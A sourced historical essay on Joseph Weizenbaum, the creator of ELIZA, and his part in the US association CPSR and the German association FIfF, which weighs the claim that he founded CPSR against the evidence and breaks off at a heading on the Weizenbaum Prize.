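# Joseph Weizenbaum's role in CPSR and Germany's FIfF

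## Who was Weizenbaum, and what led him to organisations like CPSR and FIfF?

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) was a German-American computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He wrote ELIZA, the first chatbot, and spent the second half of his career criticising the field that had made him famous. He had ties to two associations of computing professionals, one in the US and one in Germany. The US association, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), grew out of discussions in 1981, incorporated in 1983 and dissolved in 2013. The German one, the Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF), or Forum of Computer Scientists for Peace and Social Responsibility, began in 1984. Weizenbaum was 58 when the CPSR discussions began, and he had been speaking in public about the harm computers could do for ten years.

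### From Berlin to *Computer Power and Human Reason*

Weizenbaum grew up in Berlin, the second son of Jewish parents, and lost his place at a grammar school in 1934 under the Nazi race laws. *Ehrendoktor Joseph Weizenbaum*, edited by Oberquelle (2003) after the University of Hamburg gave Weizenbaum an honorary doctorate, dates the family's emigration to the United States to 1935; The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* gives 1936. They settled in Detroit. Weizenbaum studied mathematics there, interrupted his studies to serve as a military meteorologist during the war, and helped build an early digital computer. He then worked at General Electric on the system that kept the Bank of America's accounts. He came to MIT in 1963 as a visiting associate professor and, according to MIT News (2008), had tenure within four years.

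He published ELIZA in January 1966. The program searched a user's sentence for keywords, used a rule attached to the most important keyword to take the sentence apart, and used a second rule to reassemble the pieces into a reply. It could do this without understanding the sentence. The keywords and rules were stored in a separate file, the script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who mostly turns a patient's statements back into questions.

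The reactions to ELIZA alarmed Weizenbaum. Wilfried Brauer, Hamburg's first professor of computer science, described them in a speech that Oberquelle printed. Some practising psychiatrists seriously thought DOCTOR could be developed into an almost fully automatic form of psychotherapy. Users, his own secretary among the first, quickly formed an emotional bond with the program and credited it with human qualities. Many readers also took ELIZA for a general solution to making computers understand language, although Weizenbaum had warned against that reading in his papers on the program. He concluded that such programs could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", a line that Uenuma (2026) places at the start of *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*.

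His book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, published in 1976, states its two main claims in the first few pages: human beings are not machines, and people should not use computers for certain tasks, whether or not computers could do them. The second claim is the one that matters for his later politics. If it is right, showing that a machine can sentence a defendant or pick a bombing target does not settle whether it should be allowed to. The historian Loeb describes this as a shift from "could" to "should".

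Weizenbaum objected to what he called the imperialism of instrumental reason, roughly the habit of accepting only arguments from calculation and efficiency. He did not claim that artificial intelligence was impossible. One of his examples, cited in University of St Andrews lecture notes on his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, concerns scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines as a technical alternative.

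Readers still disagree about how well the book has lasted. The historian Sarasin (2022) titled his rereading *Schlecht gealtert* ("Badly aged"), while the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin research institute named after Weizenbaum, calls ELIZA and the book more topical than ever in 2026 in *About Joseph Weizenbaum*.

### Vietnam, missile defence and the Hamburg lecture

MIT was an awkward place for a man with these views. The New Republic describes him as a refugee from Nazi Germany who found himself at the centre of the military-university-industrial establishment at the height of the Vietnam War. Objecting to the war also meant objecting to his field's main funder. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), a history of CPSR's first decade, points out that military money dominated American computer science in those decades.

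There is good evidence that he did object, though only in general terms. After his death in 2008, FIfF devoted much of an issue of its journal to him. In that issue, Kreowski (2008) recalled in *Brief an das FIfF* that Weizenbaum used every opportunity to point out how entangled computing was with a militarised society. A biographical note in the same issue, which Kreowski edited with three colleagues, adds that Weizenbaum took a clear stand against the Vietnam War and anti-ballistic missile systems "long before" CPSR or FIfF existed. The introduction to an interview with him, *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, also dates his activity in the peace movement from the Vietnam War. Neither account cites a speech, a petition or a date, and the FIfF editors were writing about a friend. It is credible that he took this stand, but harder to establish how much he did about it at the time.

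According to Time's *Shelving the Safeguard*, only the war stirred American passions more than missile defence in the late 1960s. President Johnson planned to place nuclear-tipped interceptors at twelve sites around the country, and President Nixon later cut the scheme back to a "thin" shield for a few cities. Computing people had a particular reason to join the debate because such a defence would depend on computers. Some formed Computer Professionals Against ABMs, whose six-page *Organization of Computer Experts Calls ABM Project a Dangerous Mistake* (1971) is in Stanford's archives. Weizenbaum's name does not appear in the catalogue entry, so the document is evidence of the climate around him, not of anything he did. But it shows that computer experts had protested *as* computer experts about a decade before CPSR did.

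The first of his public interventions with a firm date took place in Germany. In 1971 the University of Hamburg was setting up an institute for computer science and wanted a speaker for the opening colloquium. Klaus Brunnstein, who was helping to prepare the event, carried the invitation to MIT. Weizenbaum hesitated. His German was no longer good enough, he said, and Oberquelle and Brunnstein thought his reserve understandable in someone whose family Germany had driven out. Brunnstein offered to translate the text. Weizenbaum then gave the lecture in German in November 1971, and preferred to take questions in English. The weekly *Die Zeit* printed it on 21 January 1972 under the headline "Alptraum Computer" ("Nightmare Computer"). (In a memorial speech, Brunnstein (2008), in *Gedenkrede zur Erinnerung an Joseph Weizenbaum*, puts the lecture in autumn 1972, which cannot be right, because he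 also gives January 1972 as the date of the newspaper version.)

Weizenbaum told his audience that most of the harm computers might do depended less on what the machines could do than on what the public believed they could do. He said the public got these beliefs from the computing community and the press amplified them, and he concluded that computer scientists had a duty to be modest. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972), the English version that *Science* published that May, begins by mocking the standard essay on the subject, which lists all the good things computers have done and then cautions about certain problems. According to Brauer, the article already contained every core idea of the 1976 book.

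One listener, Thomas Barthel, took a more practical point from Weizenbaum's talk. Barthel had worked as a commercial programmer for about a year before enrolling at Hamburg, and he had always blamed himself for the errors he could never quite remove from large programs. Weizenbaum explained that nobody could finish a complex program free of errors, and that the cause lay in the technology. Barthel said in a 2003 speech, which Oberquelle also printed, that this struck him like lightning. Twelve years after the talk, the same point became the main technical argument against computerised missile defence.

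Before Weizenbaum arrived in Hamburg to lecture, the founders had already agreed that their institute should differ from older ones by studying the applications and effects of computing. His lecture gave this existing plan a famous supporter, and his book later served as a textbook for it. Students in the department's seminar on computing and society, which started in 1972, often asked to discuss chapters of the book.

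### Two earlier organisations

Weizenbaum's part in the first of these was intellectual. The International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), the umbrella body of the world's computing societies, set up its Technical Committee 9 (TC 9) on the relationship between computers and society in 1976. In the FIfF memorial issue that Kreowski co-edited, Brunnstein wrote that IFIP's president, Heinz Zemanek, used Weizenbaum's arguments to push the committee through against strong resistance from Eastern European delegates, who held that computing could have no effects on society that called for criticism. Even in this account, other people set up the committee. The claim about Weizenbaum's influence rests largely on the word of Brunnstein, who knew IFIP from within and later became its president, but was also Weizenbaum's friend and translator. One of the committee's working groups gave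 Weizenbaum its first Namur Award in 1991, which is consistent with Brunnstein's account.

Weizenbaum spent much of the period from 1979 to 1981 in Germany, first in Berlin (West and East), then in Hamburg and finally in Sankt Augustin near Bonn. Christiane Floyd, a computer scientist who had known him since 1972, described these stays in the volume Oberquelle edited. Germans were already debating computing and society before he came. They were worried about computers at work, computers in weapons, data protection, and the equation of human beings with machines, and his book gave many of them a clear way to express these concerns. By Floyd's account, the book had also lost him his standing among his former peers, and he found a new community mainly in Germany. She said he became a "prophet" there, but she was speaking as an old friend at a celebration, so the word should be read with some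 caution. The visits explain why a professor in Massachusetts was so well placed to help FIfF a few years later.

Barthel met Weizenbaum again in this period. Barthel was by then an assistant at the university and had helped organise a conference on computers and progress. Speakers kept referring to "those affected" by computing, but nobody could say who they were until they stood up in the hall. They were typesetters who had lost their trade to computers and car workers who were resisting closer surveillance of their performance. At the end, the president of the Gesellschaft für Informatik, Germany's main computing society, told the organisers that he did not want the discipline to concern itself with these people any further.

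Weizenbaum was a visiting professor in Hamburg in 1980, and he and Barthel talked over lunch. Barthel described the "science shops" he had seen in Amsterdam and Utrecht, where researchers take on questions from citizens who could not otherwise pay for research. Whoever finances research influences which questions it addresses, so a centre working for employees would arrive at different ones. These conversations led to FORBIT, the Forschungs- und Beratungsstelle Informationstechnologie (Research and Advice Centre for Information Technology), which Barthel called the first science shop for computing. Barthel said that Weizenbaum "of course" took part in founding it. He made contacts, supplied ideas, appeared at events and urged the group to avoid lazy compromises. In Brunnstein's account, FORBIT came out of Hamburg's computer science department under Brauer's guidance, Barthel founded and ran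 it, and Weizenbaum accompanied it "very actively". The two accounts are compatible if Weizenbaum was an early and energetic supporter while others ran FORBIT from day to day. His last appearance in Hamburg, in December 2007, was to speak in Barthel's memory.

### The arms race and the software problem

FORBIT dealt with the workplace, while CPSR and FIfF grew out of concern about nuclear war. In 1981 the Cold War was worsening, Ronald Reagan's election had frightened many people, and the American military was relying on computers to detect an attack. The Pentagon kept in reserve the option of "launch on warning", firing land-based missiles once sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads arrive. Science for the People's *‘Launch On Warning’* lists it as one of three basic ways of protecting those missiles, alongside shooting down the incoming warheads and moving the missiles around.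 Under such a policy a false alarm could start a war, and people would have very little time to catch the mistake.

Programmers knew how often software fails, so they could speak about it with more authority than other peace groups. Finn and DuPont trace CPSR to a mailing list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where a few computer professionals began to discuss the danger. Their model was Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group that drew on its medical expertise to oppose nuclear war. Some of them had also taken ideas from Computer People for Peace, which had been active around 1970.

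In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a US programme to build a computer-controlled defence against nuclear missiles. The press called it "Star Wars". Its software would have to respond to an attack almost at once and direct the interception of missiles in space. Critics argued that software of this size was bound to contain errors, that nobody could test it under the conditions in which it had to work, and that an enemy could always attack in a way its designers had not foreseen. David Parnas, a software specialist on SDI's own advisory panel, resigned in 1985 because he thought the programme's goals unattainable, though he did not share all of CPSR's objections to computers in nuclear weapons research. *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a collection of Jacky's articles from the time, includes his 1985 explanation of the software problem for readers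 of *The Atlantic*, which he believes was the first in a popular magazine.

The profession was divided. The Strategic Computing Initiative, a parallel military programme of 1983, offered money for research on artificial intelligence. Finn and DuPont found that it had broad support among computer scientists, including colleagues of CPSR's founders. These supporters expected it to advance the field for generations.

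Weizenbaum hardly had to change his position to join the critics. His 1976 book has a chapter on incomprehensible programs, systems so large that nobody understands them as a whole. Brunnstein complained that readers who knew the book for its attack on artificial intelligence tended to miss this part. The biographical note in the FIfF memorial issue lists Weizenbaum among the leading figures in the campaign against SDI. He also brought an argument that did not depend on software errors. Early CPSR members debated whether to say that such systems would not work or that building them was wrong, and much of their public case rested on the first claim. The landmine story shows the weakness of that case, because someone who objects only that a weapon will fail is in effect asking for a better one.

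The quarrel was more immediate in West Germany because NATO was about to station new American cruise and Pershing II missiles there. In Oberquelle's volume, Bernd Neumann, an artificial intelligence researcher at Hamburg, recalled how it reached his lecture course on pattern recognition. Cruise missiles then navigated by matching radar readings of the ground against a stored relief map, and his students asked whether anyone should still be working on pattern recognition. The class decided that the subject had enough peaceful uses to continue. Neumann credited Weizenbaum with making the field confront such questions, but he could not remember any colleague who had immediately changed speciality because of them.

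## Did Weizenbaum found CPSR, and why did it honour him in 1988?

Weizenbaum almost certainly did not found CPSR. Computer scientists in and around Palo Alto, California, founded it, and their own accounts and the archives show fairly well how they did it. CPSR honoured him in 1988 because its president believed that Weizenbaum's teaching and writing had made many of its members care about the social effects of their work.

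### A message at Xerox PARC

CPSR began with a message from Severo Ornstein, a hardware engineer, to his colleagues at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). Early in his career he had worked on SAGE, a military air-defence system, and he later helped build the machines that passed messages around the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In an oral history from the Computer History Museum (2016), he said he had left his previous employer because the work there was becoming increasingly military. He had strongly opposed the Vietnam War, but he noticed his colleagues never talked about politics at work. After Reagan's election he was frightened enough to do so himself. He wrote to a large part of PARC that he was worried about nuclear war and asked what they thought.

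People replied almost at once. Some told him he had no business raising such things at work, and others thought the country had to be strong. Those who agreed with him started talking to each other, and researchers from Stanford University and other computer professionals nearby soon joined them. According to SNAC's *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility*, an entry in an online catalogue of archives, the discussion began in October 1981, the group held an organising meeting in June 1982, and CPSR incorporated in March 1983. Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007* also dates the start of the discussion to October 1981 but puts the creation of CPSR in 1982, when the group chose its name, so the sources differ only over which step counts as the founding.

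Ornstein and his wife, Laura Gould, who also worked at PARC, did much of the work of keeping CPSR going. They had meant to move to Europe when they retired, but stayed in California because there was nobody else to run it. Brian Cantwell Smith was the first president. Lucy Suchman and John Larson co-directed the Palo Alto chapter. Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, was involved by the summer of 1982. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as a national board member from 1984 to 1996 and president from 1987 to 1990.

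The founders copied the chapter structure of Physicians for Social Responsibility, and Ornstein later thought this might have been a mistake. There are doctors everywhere, but the computer researchers CPSR wanted were concentrated around Palo Alto and Boston. He doubted that CPSR could ever have found many members in Montana.

### Who called him a founder?

In 2008, the year Weizenbaum died, the German peace campaigner Reiner Braun called him a founder of CPSR. The German computer scientist Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski later made the same claim. An obituary in the trade paper *EE Times* also called him a founder, and at least one blog repeated the claim from there.

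The blog was Grand Text Auto, which covered digital art and literature. Its short death notice, *Joseph Weizenbaum, 85* (2008), originally described him as a co-founder of CPSR. On 9 March, the day after it appeared, a reader commented that this might be wrong and that CPSR had only given him an award. The reader linked to the award speech and to CPSR's timeline and list of past board members. Nine hours later the blogger replied that the claim had come from the *EE Times* obituary, "which seems to have been in error". The notice now mentions only the award. Neither claimed first-hand knowledge of the founding, but the reader had cited CPSR's own records.

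The founders' accounts support the correction. Ornstein did not mention Weizenbaum when he described how CPSR started. Weizenbaum had come up earlier in the same interview, but only as the creator of ELIZA, which Ornstein considered "a bit of a fraud". Finn and DuPont interviewed seven leading members, including Ornstein, Smith, Suchman and Winograd, and read Winograd's papers, but their history does not mention Weizenbaum. The claim is also unlikely because Ornstein's message went round inside one company in California, while Weizenbaum was a professor in Massachusetts who had spent much of the previous two years in Germany.

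No available source names an office that Weizenbaum held in CPSR, a chapter he worked in or a talk he gave for it. Klaus Brunnstein, in the memorial issue that Kreowski co-edited, refers to Weizenbaum's work in both FIfF and CPSR but gives no example from CPSR. He could easily have done something that left little trace, because Boston had an active chapter nearby and Finn and DuPont concentrate on Palo Alto and the national leadership. CPSR gave Stanford 96 boxes of its records in 2008, and according to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility records, 1980-2004* (2019), archivists had not yet processed them. The Online Archive of California also lists a folder under Weizenbaum's name among Winograd's papers. Something in these collections might show that he was an active member. Evidence that he was a founder would be much more surprising, because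 the founders have told their story several times.

People in Germany who learned about CPSR from Weizenbaum could have mistaken him for one of its founders. Thomas Barthel of FORBIT, the Hamburg advice centre, for example, first heard from Weizenbaum that a German offshoot of CPSR was about to start.

### The Norbert Wiener Award

CPSR created the Norbert Wiener Award for Social and Professional Responsibility in 1987. Wiener was the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and he refused to do military research after the Second World War. CPSR gave the award for outstanding contributions to social responsibility in computing, according to its own description, which Schneier (2008) quoted in *Norbert Wiener Award* when he received the award. CPSR wanted to recognise people who took a broad view of the social issues and saw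 why the public needed to understand science, and it hoped that sharing such concerns would lead to action.

The first award went to David Parnas, who had resigned from SDI's advisory panel. Parnas was an ally from outside CPSR, so the award was clearly not just a way of thanking the people who ran the association. The ceremony was at MIT, where Wiener had worked for more than forty years, according to the opening of the presentation speech, which a publisher's website lists under the unlikely title *Versions of the Tasks Set*. Weizenbaum received the second award in 1988, followed by Daniel McCracken in 1989 and Kristen Nygaard in 1990, according to the list of winners kept by the IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT).

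As CPSR's president, Winograd gave the speech honouring Weizenbaum, and Kreowski and his co-editors reprinted parts of it in 2008. Winograd said that Wiener might be CPSR's patron saint, but Weizenbaum had "a much more direct influence" on their all being there that evening. Many of them had been his students at MIT, and his work had influenced the thinking of many others who had never studied there. Winograd had known Weizenbaum for more than twenty years, and said this contact had strongly influenced his own concern with the ethics of computing. He added that everyone in CPSR could trace some part of their concern back to Weizenbaum.

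Winograd's speech is good evidence about Winograd himself and much weaker evidence about everyone else, and people exaggerate in award speeches. But it also counts against the claim that Weizenbaum founded CPSR. Winograd was explaining why CPSR existed and what it owed to Weizenbaum, and he talked about teaching and ideas. If Weizenbaum had helped set up the association, Winograd would probably have said so.

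Winograd also answered critics who called Weizenbaum a Luddite, meaning someone with an irrational fear of all science and technology. He thought anyone who questioned the sanctity of modern science and argued for a more fundamental kind of wisdom could expect that charge. In his view, a deeper reading showed that Weizenbaum was criticising how people used technology, not technology itself.

The charge was unfair, but Winograd's answer makes Weizenbaum sound milder than he was. In an article from early 2008, which Kreowski quotes in his letter to FIfF, Weizenbaum wrote that science and the technologies derived from it are not value-free. They take their values from the society around them, which in a highly militarised society means the values of the military. If so, it is not enough to ask how people use a finished machine, because those values have already affected what gets built. Yet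 Weizenbaum did not seem to fear all science, since he also thought that science in a reasonable society would be reasonable and humane, and that what humanity already knows could turn the earth into a paradise. He wrote the article twenty years after Winograd's speech, though, and may have put the point less strongly in 1988.

### Does Winograd's claim fit what CPSR did?

In 1988 CPSR was near its peak, which Finn and DuPont put at 21 chapters and 3,100 paying members in 1988–89. It had grown mainly by explaining to the public why computers in weapons systems could fail. In an early newspaper advertisement, it warned that a computer failure or human error could accidentally start a nuclear war. In 1984 Ornstein, Smith and Suchman wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that artificial intelligence systems may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations, and so should not be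 allowed to make decisions where a mistake could be devastating. Members also toured the country with a slide show about the risks of computers in war.

Because of this work, the National Computer Conference refused CPSR a booth in 1983, and some members lost professional opportunities in a field that depended on military money. But most members had secure jobs. PARC's management did not support their activism but did not threaten them over it either.

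Much of this resembles the modesty that Weizenbaum had asked of computer scientists in his Hamburg lecture. CPSR's members spent the 1980s telling the public what computers could not do, and saw this as a duty that came with their expertise. Their general statement of 1982 deplored the use of "our knowledge and skills" for weapons that added more to the common danger than to anyone's security. Suchman often led the discussions about whether CPSR should call such weapons wrong as well as unreliable, and Weizenbaum would have had no doubt that it should.

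But the founders could have reached these positions without him, from their own experience as programmers. Ornstein traced his concern to the Vietnam War and his years on military projects, and said that he had looked to the physicians' group "quite a lot" when organising CPSR. Even Winograd had more than one source for his politics, since he had belonged to the older group Computer People for Peace. Winograd's claim that everyone in CPSR owed something to Weizenbaum goes further than the evidence. More plausibly, Weizenbaum influenced some important members, Winograd above all, and his book gave others arguments for a position they already held.

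The claim fits CPSR's later history less well. By the time of the award, its members were working on much more than nuclear war. One group dealt with computers in the workplace. Another examined the FBI's plans for its national crime database, and CPSR published a report on them in 1988. Finn and DuPont write that the FBI then dropped the system, but in the letter they cite, Eric Roberts, a later CPSR president, says only that the FBI gave up a proposed facility for tracking people's movements, including people not charged with a crime. CPSR also held the first American conference on participatory design, a Scandinavian approach that involves workers in designing the systems they will use.

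Then the Cold War ended, and with it the danger that had brought most of the founders together. Foundation grants dwindled, and in 1989 CPSR had its worst financial crisis so far. In 1990 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new campaign for civil liberties online, gave CPSR $275,000 for work on the same issue, the largest donation it had ever received. The money probably saved CPSR, but it also sped up a change that several founders disliked. Winograd complained in 1991 that lawyers were doing most of the civil liberties work and that their arguments were legal and social, so he could add little as a computer scientist. Ornstein agreed. Winograd even suggested splitting CPSR into one organisation for civil liberties and another for left-wing computer professionals. Meanwhile the Washington office was becoming good at lobbying, which the early CPSR had largely avoided. In 1994 CPSR helped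 launch the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which still campaigns for privacy.

Finn and DuPont describe the change using the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's terms. The early CPSR saw technology as carrying its own values and shaping society, so it wanted limits on computers in war. The later CPSR was more inclined to see technology as a tool that good design could turn to good ends, and it often argued for more technology. Weizenbaum was much closer to the early position, so any influence he had on CPSR is easiest to see in its first decade, before the money and most of the new members came from people who were optimistic about computers.

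CPSR never recovered its earlier size. It had 2,100 members in 1991 and 1,800 in 1995. On 7 May 2013, in *CPSR dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, Schuler (2013) told the remaining subscribers to its mailing list that the association no longer existed. He also announced a last award, for Chapman, a former Green Beret who had been CPSR's executive director for six years and had tried to move government funding for computer research away from the military. Chapman had died in a kayaking accident. SSIT took over the Norbert Wiener Award and invited former CPSR members to keep nominating candidates and helping to choose the winners.

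## What did Weizenbaum do for FIfF?

Weizenbaum's role in FIfF is much better documented than his role in CPSR, which FIfF outlived. He recruited people for FIfF's founding meeting and attended it, spoke at its conferences, and was on its board when he died. But other people started FIfF and did most of the work of running it.

### The meeting in Bonn

FIfF came partly out of a quarrel with the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the computing society whose president had not wanted the discipline to concern itself with workers harmed by computers. In 1983 five professors, among them the computer scientists Klaus Haefner, Siekmann and Steinmüller, lodged a constitutional complaint against computerised early-warning and decision systems for nuclear war in Europe. They thought that NATO's new missiles would make such systems necessary, and that the systems would make an accidental nuclear war even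 more likely. Before the complaint failed, the professors tried to inform the society's members by putting a leaflet in its journal, but the society's board refused to distribute it. Hans-Jörg Kreowski, a Bremen computer scientist and founding member of FIfF, gave this account in FIfF's anniversary issue (FIfF, 2004). He wrote that some computer scientists considered the refusal censorship, and that the founding of FIfF was one consequence.

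FIfF's founding had other causes. Streibl (2009), in *Das Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF) e.V*, mentions a summer 1983 initiative called "Computer scientists warn of programmed nuclear war" and a peace group that started that year in Bremen's department of mathematics and computer science. German doctors, teachers and psychologists had set up peace organisations in 1982, and in July 1983 more than 3,000 scientists protested against nuclear arms at a congress in Mainz. Computer scientists joined rather late and had CPSR as a model.

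FIfF's founding assembly met in Bonn on 2 June 1984. In a 2004 article, Kreowski wrote that it took place in the autumn with about 250 people present. The season must be wrong, because his own report on the founding appeared in FIfF's first newsletter in August, but the attendance figure may still be right. In that report he wrote that FIfF's purpose was to investigate, criticise and publicise the use of computers in armaments and war, and to point out alternatives. It was later to deal with computers as a means of destroying jobs and of state control. Surveillance was already a public issue in West Germany, where the Constitutional Court had stopped a national census in December 1983 and recognised citizens' right to decide about their own data.

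It is not clear who sent out the invitations. In a speech honouring Christiane Floyd, published in FIfF's *Verleihung der Weizenbaum-Medaille 2021* (2022), Britta Schinzel and Kreowski called her the initiator and driving force. Floyd, a professor of software engineering in West Berlin, became the first chair. In her reply, she said that FIfF had grown out of the peace movement in a decentralised way, from groups all over West Germany. The two accounts are compatible if Floyd brought together people who were already active locally.

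Weizenbaum also influenced what FIfF stood for through Floyd, who wrote a ten-page position paper for the first newsletter proposing three kinds of limit on responsible computer use. People should not use computers where they place misguided trust in what programs can do, or where they wrongly equate human beings with machines. The third limit, a moral and political one that she credited to Weizenbaum, was that nobody should try to do with computers what would be impermissible without them. Most of the founders had come because of the arms race, but Floyd's limits applied equally to offices and hospitals. She also said that Weizenbaum's 1980 Berlin seminar on transparent systems had brought her and her colleague Reinhard Keil together in a shared wish to make responsibility a part of computing.

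### A telephone call and some Pentagon papers

Shortly before the meeting, Weizenbaum telephoned Thomas Barthel, his friend from the Hamburg advice centre FORBIT, and told him he had to come to Bonn because a German offshoot of CPSR was about to start there. Barthel described the call in his 2003 speech, partly reprinted in *Joseph Weizenbaum*, the collection of tributes in FIfF's memorial issue. According to Barthel, Weizenbaum took it for granted that he should mobilise every computer scientist he could. Barthel said Weizenbaum only wanted critical computer scientists to have a mouthpiece, and was not after influence or "a little post".

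Barthel was speaking nineteen years later, at a celebration for his friend, so the wording of the call is probably approximate. But he was describing his own experience, so his account is the best single piece of evidence about Weizenbaum's role in the founding. It suggests that others had already arranged the meeting. Weizenbaum knew about it and wanted it to succeed, and after his long stays in Germany he knew whom to call.

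He also brought strategy papers from the Pentagon that were hard to get in Germany. Kreowski and his fellow editors reported this in the memorial issue in 2008. Ten years later, FIfF repeated their sentence almost word for word in a press release and in a speech written by Kreowski, so the three reports count as one piece of evidence. As a founding member, Kreowski may well have seen the papers himself, but he did not say which papers they were or what FIfF did with them.

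Such papers would have been useful to FIfF, which needed documents to show how armies planned to use computers. An MIT professor could get them more easily than a lecturer in Bremen. Ute Bernhardt and Ingo Ruhmann, who both later served on FIfF's board, recalled in FIfF's anniversary issue that the military origins of computing were still obscure in the early 1980s, and that anyone who looked into them made few friends in the field. They counted this research, and the profession's unwillingness to face it, among the reasons for founding FIfF.

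Streibl adds that Weizenbaum and Alan Borning, another American computer scientist, attended the founding assembly as representatives of CPSR. Streibl did not join FIfF until 1988, so he cannot have seen this himself. If he is right, this is the most definite report of Weizenbaum's work for CPSR. It would also help to explain why Germans took Weizenbaum for a founder of CPSR, since many of them would have first encountered the organization through him.

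That mistake predates the obituaries. In June 2004 FIfF printed an interview with Weizenbaum about ELIZA and described him in the accompanying biographical note as a co-founder of both CPSR and FIfF. He was on FIfF's board at the time and could have objected, so the claim carries slightly more weight there than it would in an obituary, but he may not have read the note or may not have minded. Reiner Braun's 2008 claim also covered both associations, and Christine Fischer, a former board member, wrote that year that Weizenbaum had played a major part in founding both.

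Weizenbaum can fairly be called a co-founder of FIfF, since he recruited for the founding meeting, attended it and brought material for the new group to work on, although he shares the title with many others. He did nothing comparable for CPSR. FIfF's own descriptions of his role vary. Its chairman Stefan Hügel said in a speech printed by FIfF (2017) that Weizenbaum had "promoted" the founding, while FIfF (2018) gave him a major part in it in a press release. Ulrich Klotz, a member of the advisory board, went furthest, suggesting in 2008 that without Weizenbaum FIfF would "perhaps" never have come about. Given the local groups, the quarrel over the leaflet and the example of CPSR, it seems more likely that something similar would have started anyway.

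### How Ralf Streibl became a member

In 1988 Weizenbaum was patron of FIfF's annual conference in Hamburg and opened it with a speech on what computer scientists owe the public. Ralf Streibl, who later wrote the history of FIfF, was in the audience. He was a psychology student at Erlangen, active in the peace movement and interested in computers. FIfF members at his university had told him about the conference, and he went on impulse. At first he felt a little exotic among so many computer scientists. Then he noticed that many of them also kept their distance from the "typical" computer scientist, and he filled in his membership form before the conference ended.

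In his 2008 tribute, Streibl quoted the opening speech, but said he had been impressed by how seriously the participants examined their own field and their own responsibility. In 2004 he had also mentioned a debate between Haefner and Kreowski about teaching computing in schools, and a talk on artificial intelligence by Wolfgang Coy, then a professor in Bremen. Weizenbaum helped to set the tone of the conference that won Streibl over, though the members in Erlangen had got him to attend.

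For five years he did little more than read the journal. In 1993 he took a job at the University of Bremen, where members were preparing FIfF's tenth-anniversary conference, and he soon became closely involved. He sat on the board from 1997 to 2003, helped to organise three annual conferences and ran the office for three years after it moved to Bremen. The speech may have helped to recruit him, but he became active only when a local group had work for him to do.

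After that, Weizenbaum's influence on Streibl was more personal. Streibl remembered him studying the guests at a hotel breakfast in 2003, during a congress in Göttingen on science and peace. Streibl thought, though he was no longer sure, that the buffet's layout interested Weizenbaum because it forced people to take odd routes. Weizenbaum had a habit of turning such small things into questions. Streibl compared this to Socratic midwifery, and said it had taught him that an uncomfortable joke can stay with people longer than a long scholarly analysis. He admitted that others found Weizenbaum's lectures unscientific, moralising or too simple.

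### Paderborn, a glass prize and the board

The 1997 annual conference in Paderborn was about the role of critical experts in the information society. Weizenbaum spent the day in a working group on military software that Streibl and Peter Ansorge had organised. The group's title, "SoftWEHRtechnik", was a pun on the German words for software engineering and defence technology. In the evening he gave a public lecture on his "path into dissidence".

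Dietrich Meyer-Ebrecht, an Aachen professor of image processing who later joined FIfF's board, remembered Weizenbaum telling an audience in Paderborn, probably on that evening, about the first time he dared to criticise his field in public, at MIT. Weizenbaum had been surprised that nothing happened: "they didn't sack me". The story must have encouraged people who worried about their careers. Meyer-Ebrecht had himself heard the warning that you could do such a thing only once or twice before your career was over. But Weizenbaum had been a famous professor with tenure, and a young programmer at an arms company could not count on the same treatment.

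A few months later he was a visiting professor in Bremen for a semester, and the department gave a party for his 75th birthday on 8 January 1998. At the party, Streibl presented him with the first FIfF Prize on behalf of the board, for his commitment to responsibility in computing. It was an angular glass object engraved with FIfF's logo, his name and the date. The second prize went in 2001 to David Parnas, whom CPSR had honoured before Weizenbaum.

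Weizenbaum was on FIfF's board by June 2004 at the latest, when the journal listed him as one of its ten members. Dirk Siefkes, a Berlin computer scientist on the advisory board, wrote that he stayed on it to the end, meaning until his death in March 2008. It is not clear when he joined, but Coy and the 2018 press release both describe his service as long, so it may well have begun some years before 2004.

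Weizenbaum's seat on the board involved little routine work. Siefkes wrote that he was not often active there but turned up when it mattered, and Coy wrote that people understood the position as an honorary chairmanship. Both men admired him and had no reason to play down what he did, so their remarks are more convincing than most of the praise in the memorial issue. FIfF gained a famous name and a good speaker, while people like Kreowski and Streibl kept it going.

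He did attend the twentieth anniversary in Berlin in 2004, where he joined Fischer on a panel about FIfF's future. Two years later, aged 83, he opened a congress in Berlin on computing and armaments. Braun, who was there, was surprised by how many young people had come. Weizenbaum talked about arms as a driver of innovation and reminded the audience, almost imploringly, of their responsibility as future engineers and scientists. Braun does not say who organised the congress, but it was not FIfF's annual conference, which took place in Bremen that year. The appearance is therefore better evidence of Weizenbaum's lasting interest in the subject than of his service to the association.

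By then FIfF had largely turned away from the military use of computing, despite having peace in its name. In the open letter that FIfF (2008) printed after Weizenbaum's death, its chairman, Kreowski, called him "without question" FIfF's most prominent member. He also admitted that the military use of computing, which had played a leading role in the early years, was no longer FIfF's focus and would have to be rediscovered. CPSR had made a similar shift when the Cold War ended. FIfF gave more attention to fighting surveillance, especially after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when its members warned that governments would use terrorism as a pretext to restrict civil liberties. Weizenbaum never dropped the military theme, but his presence on the board did not keep FIfF focused on it.

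### The Weizenbaum Prize

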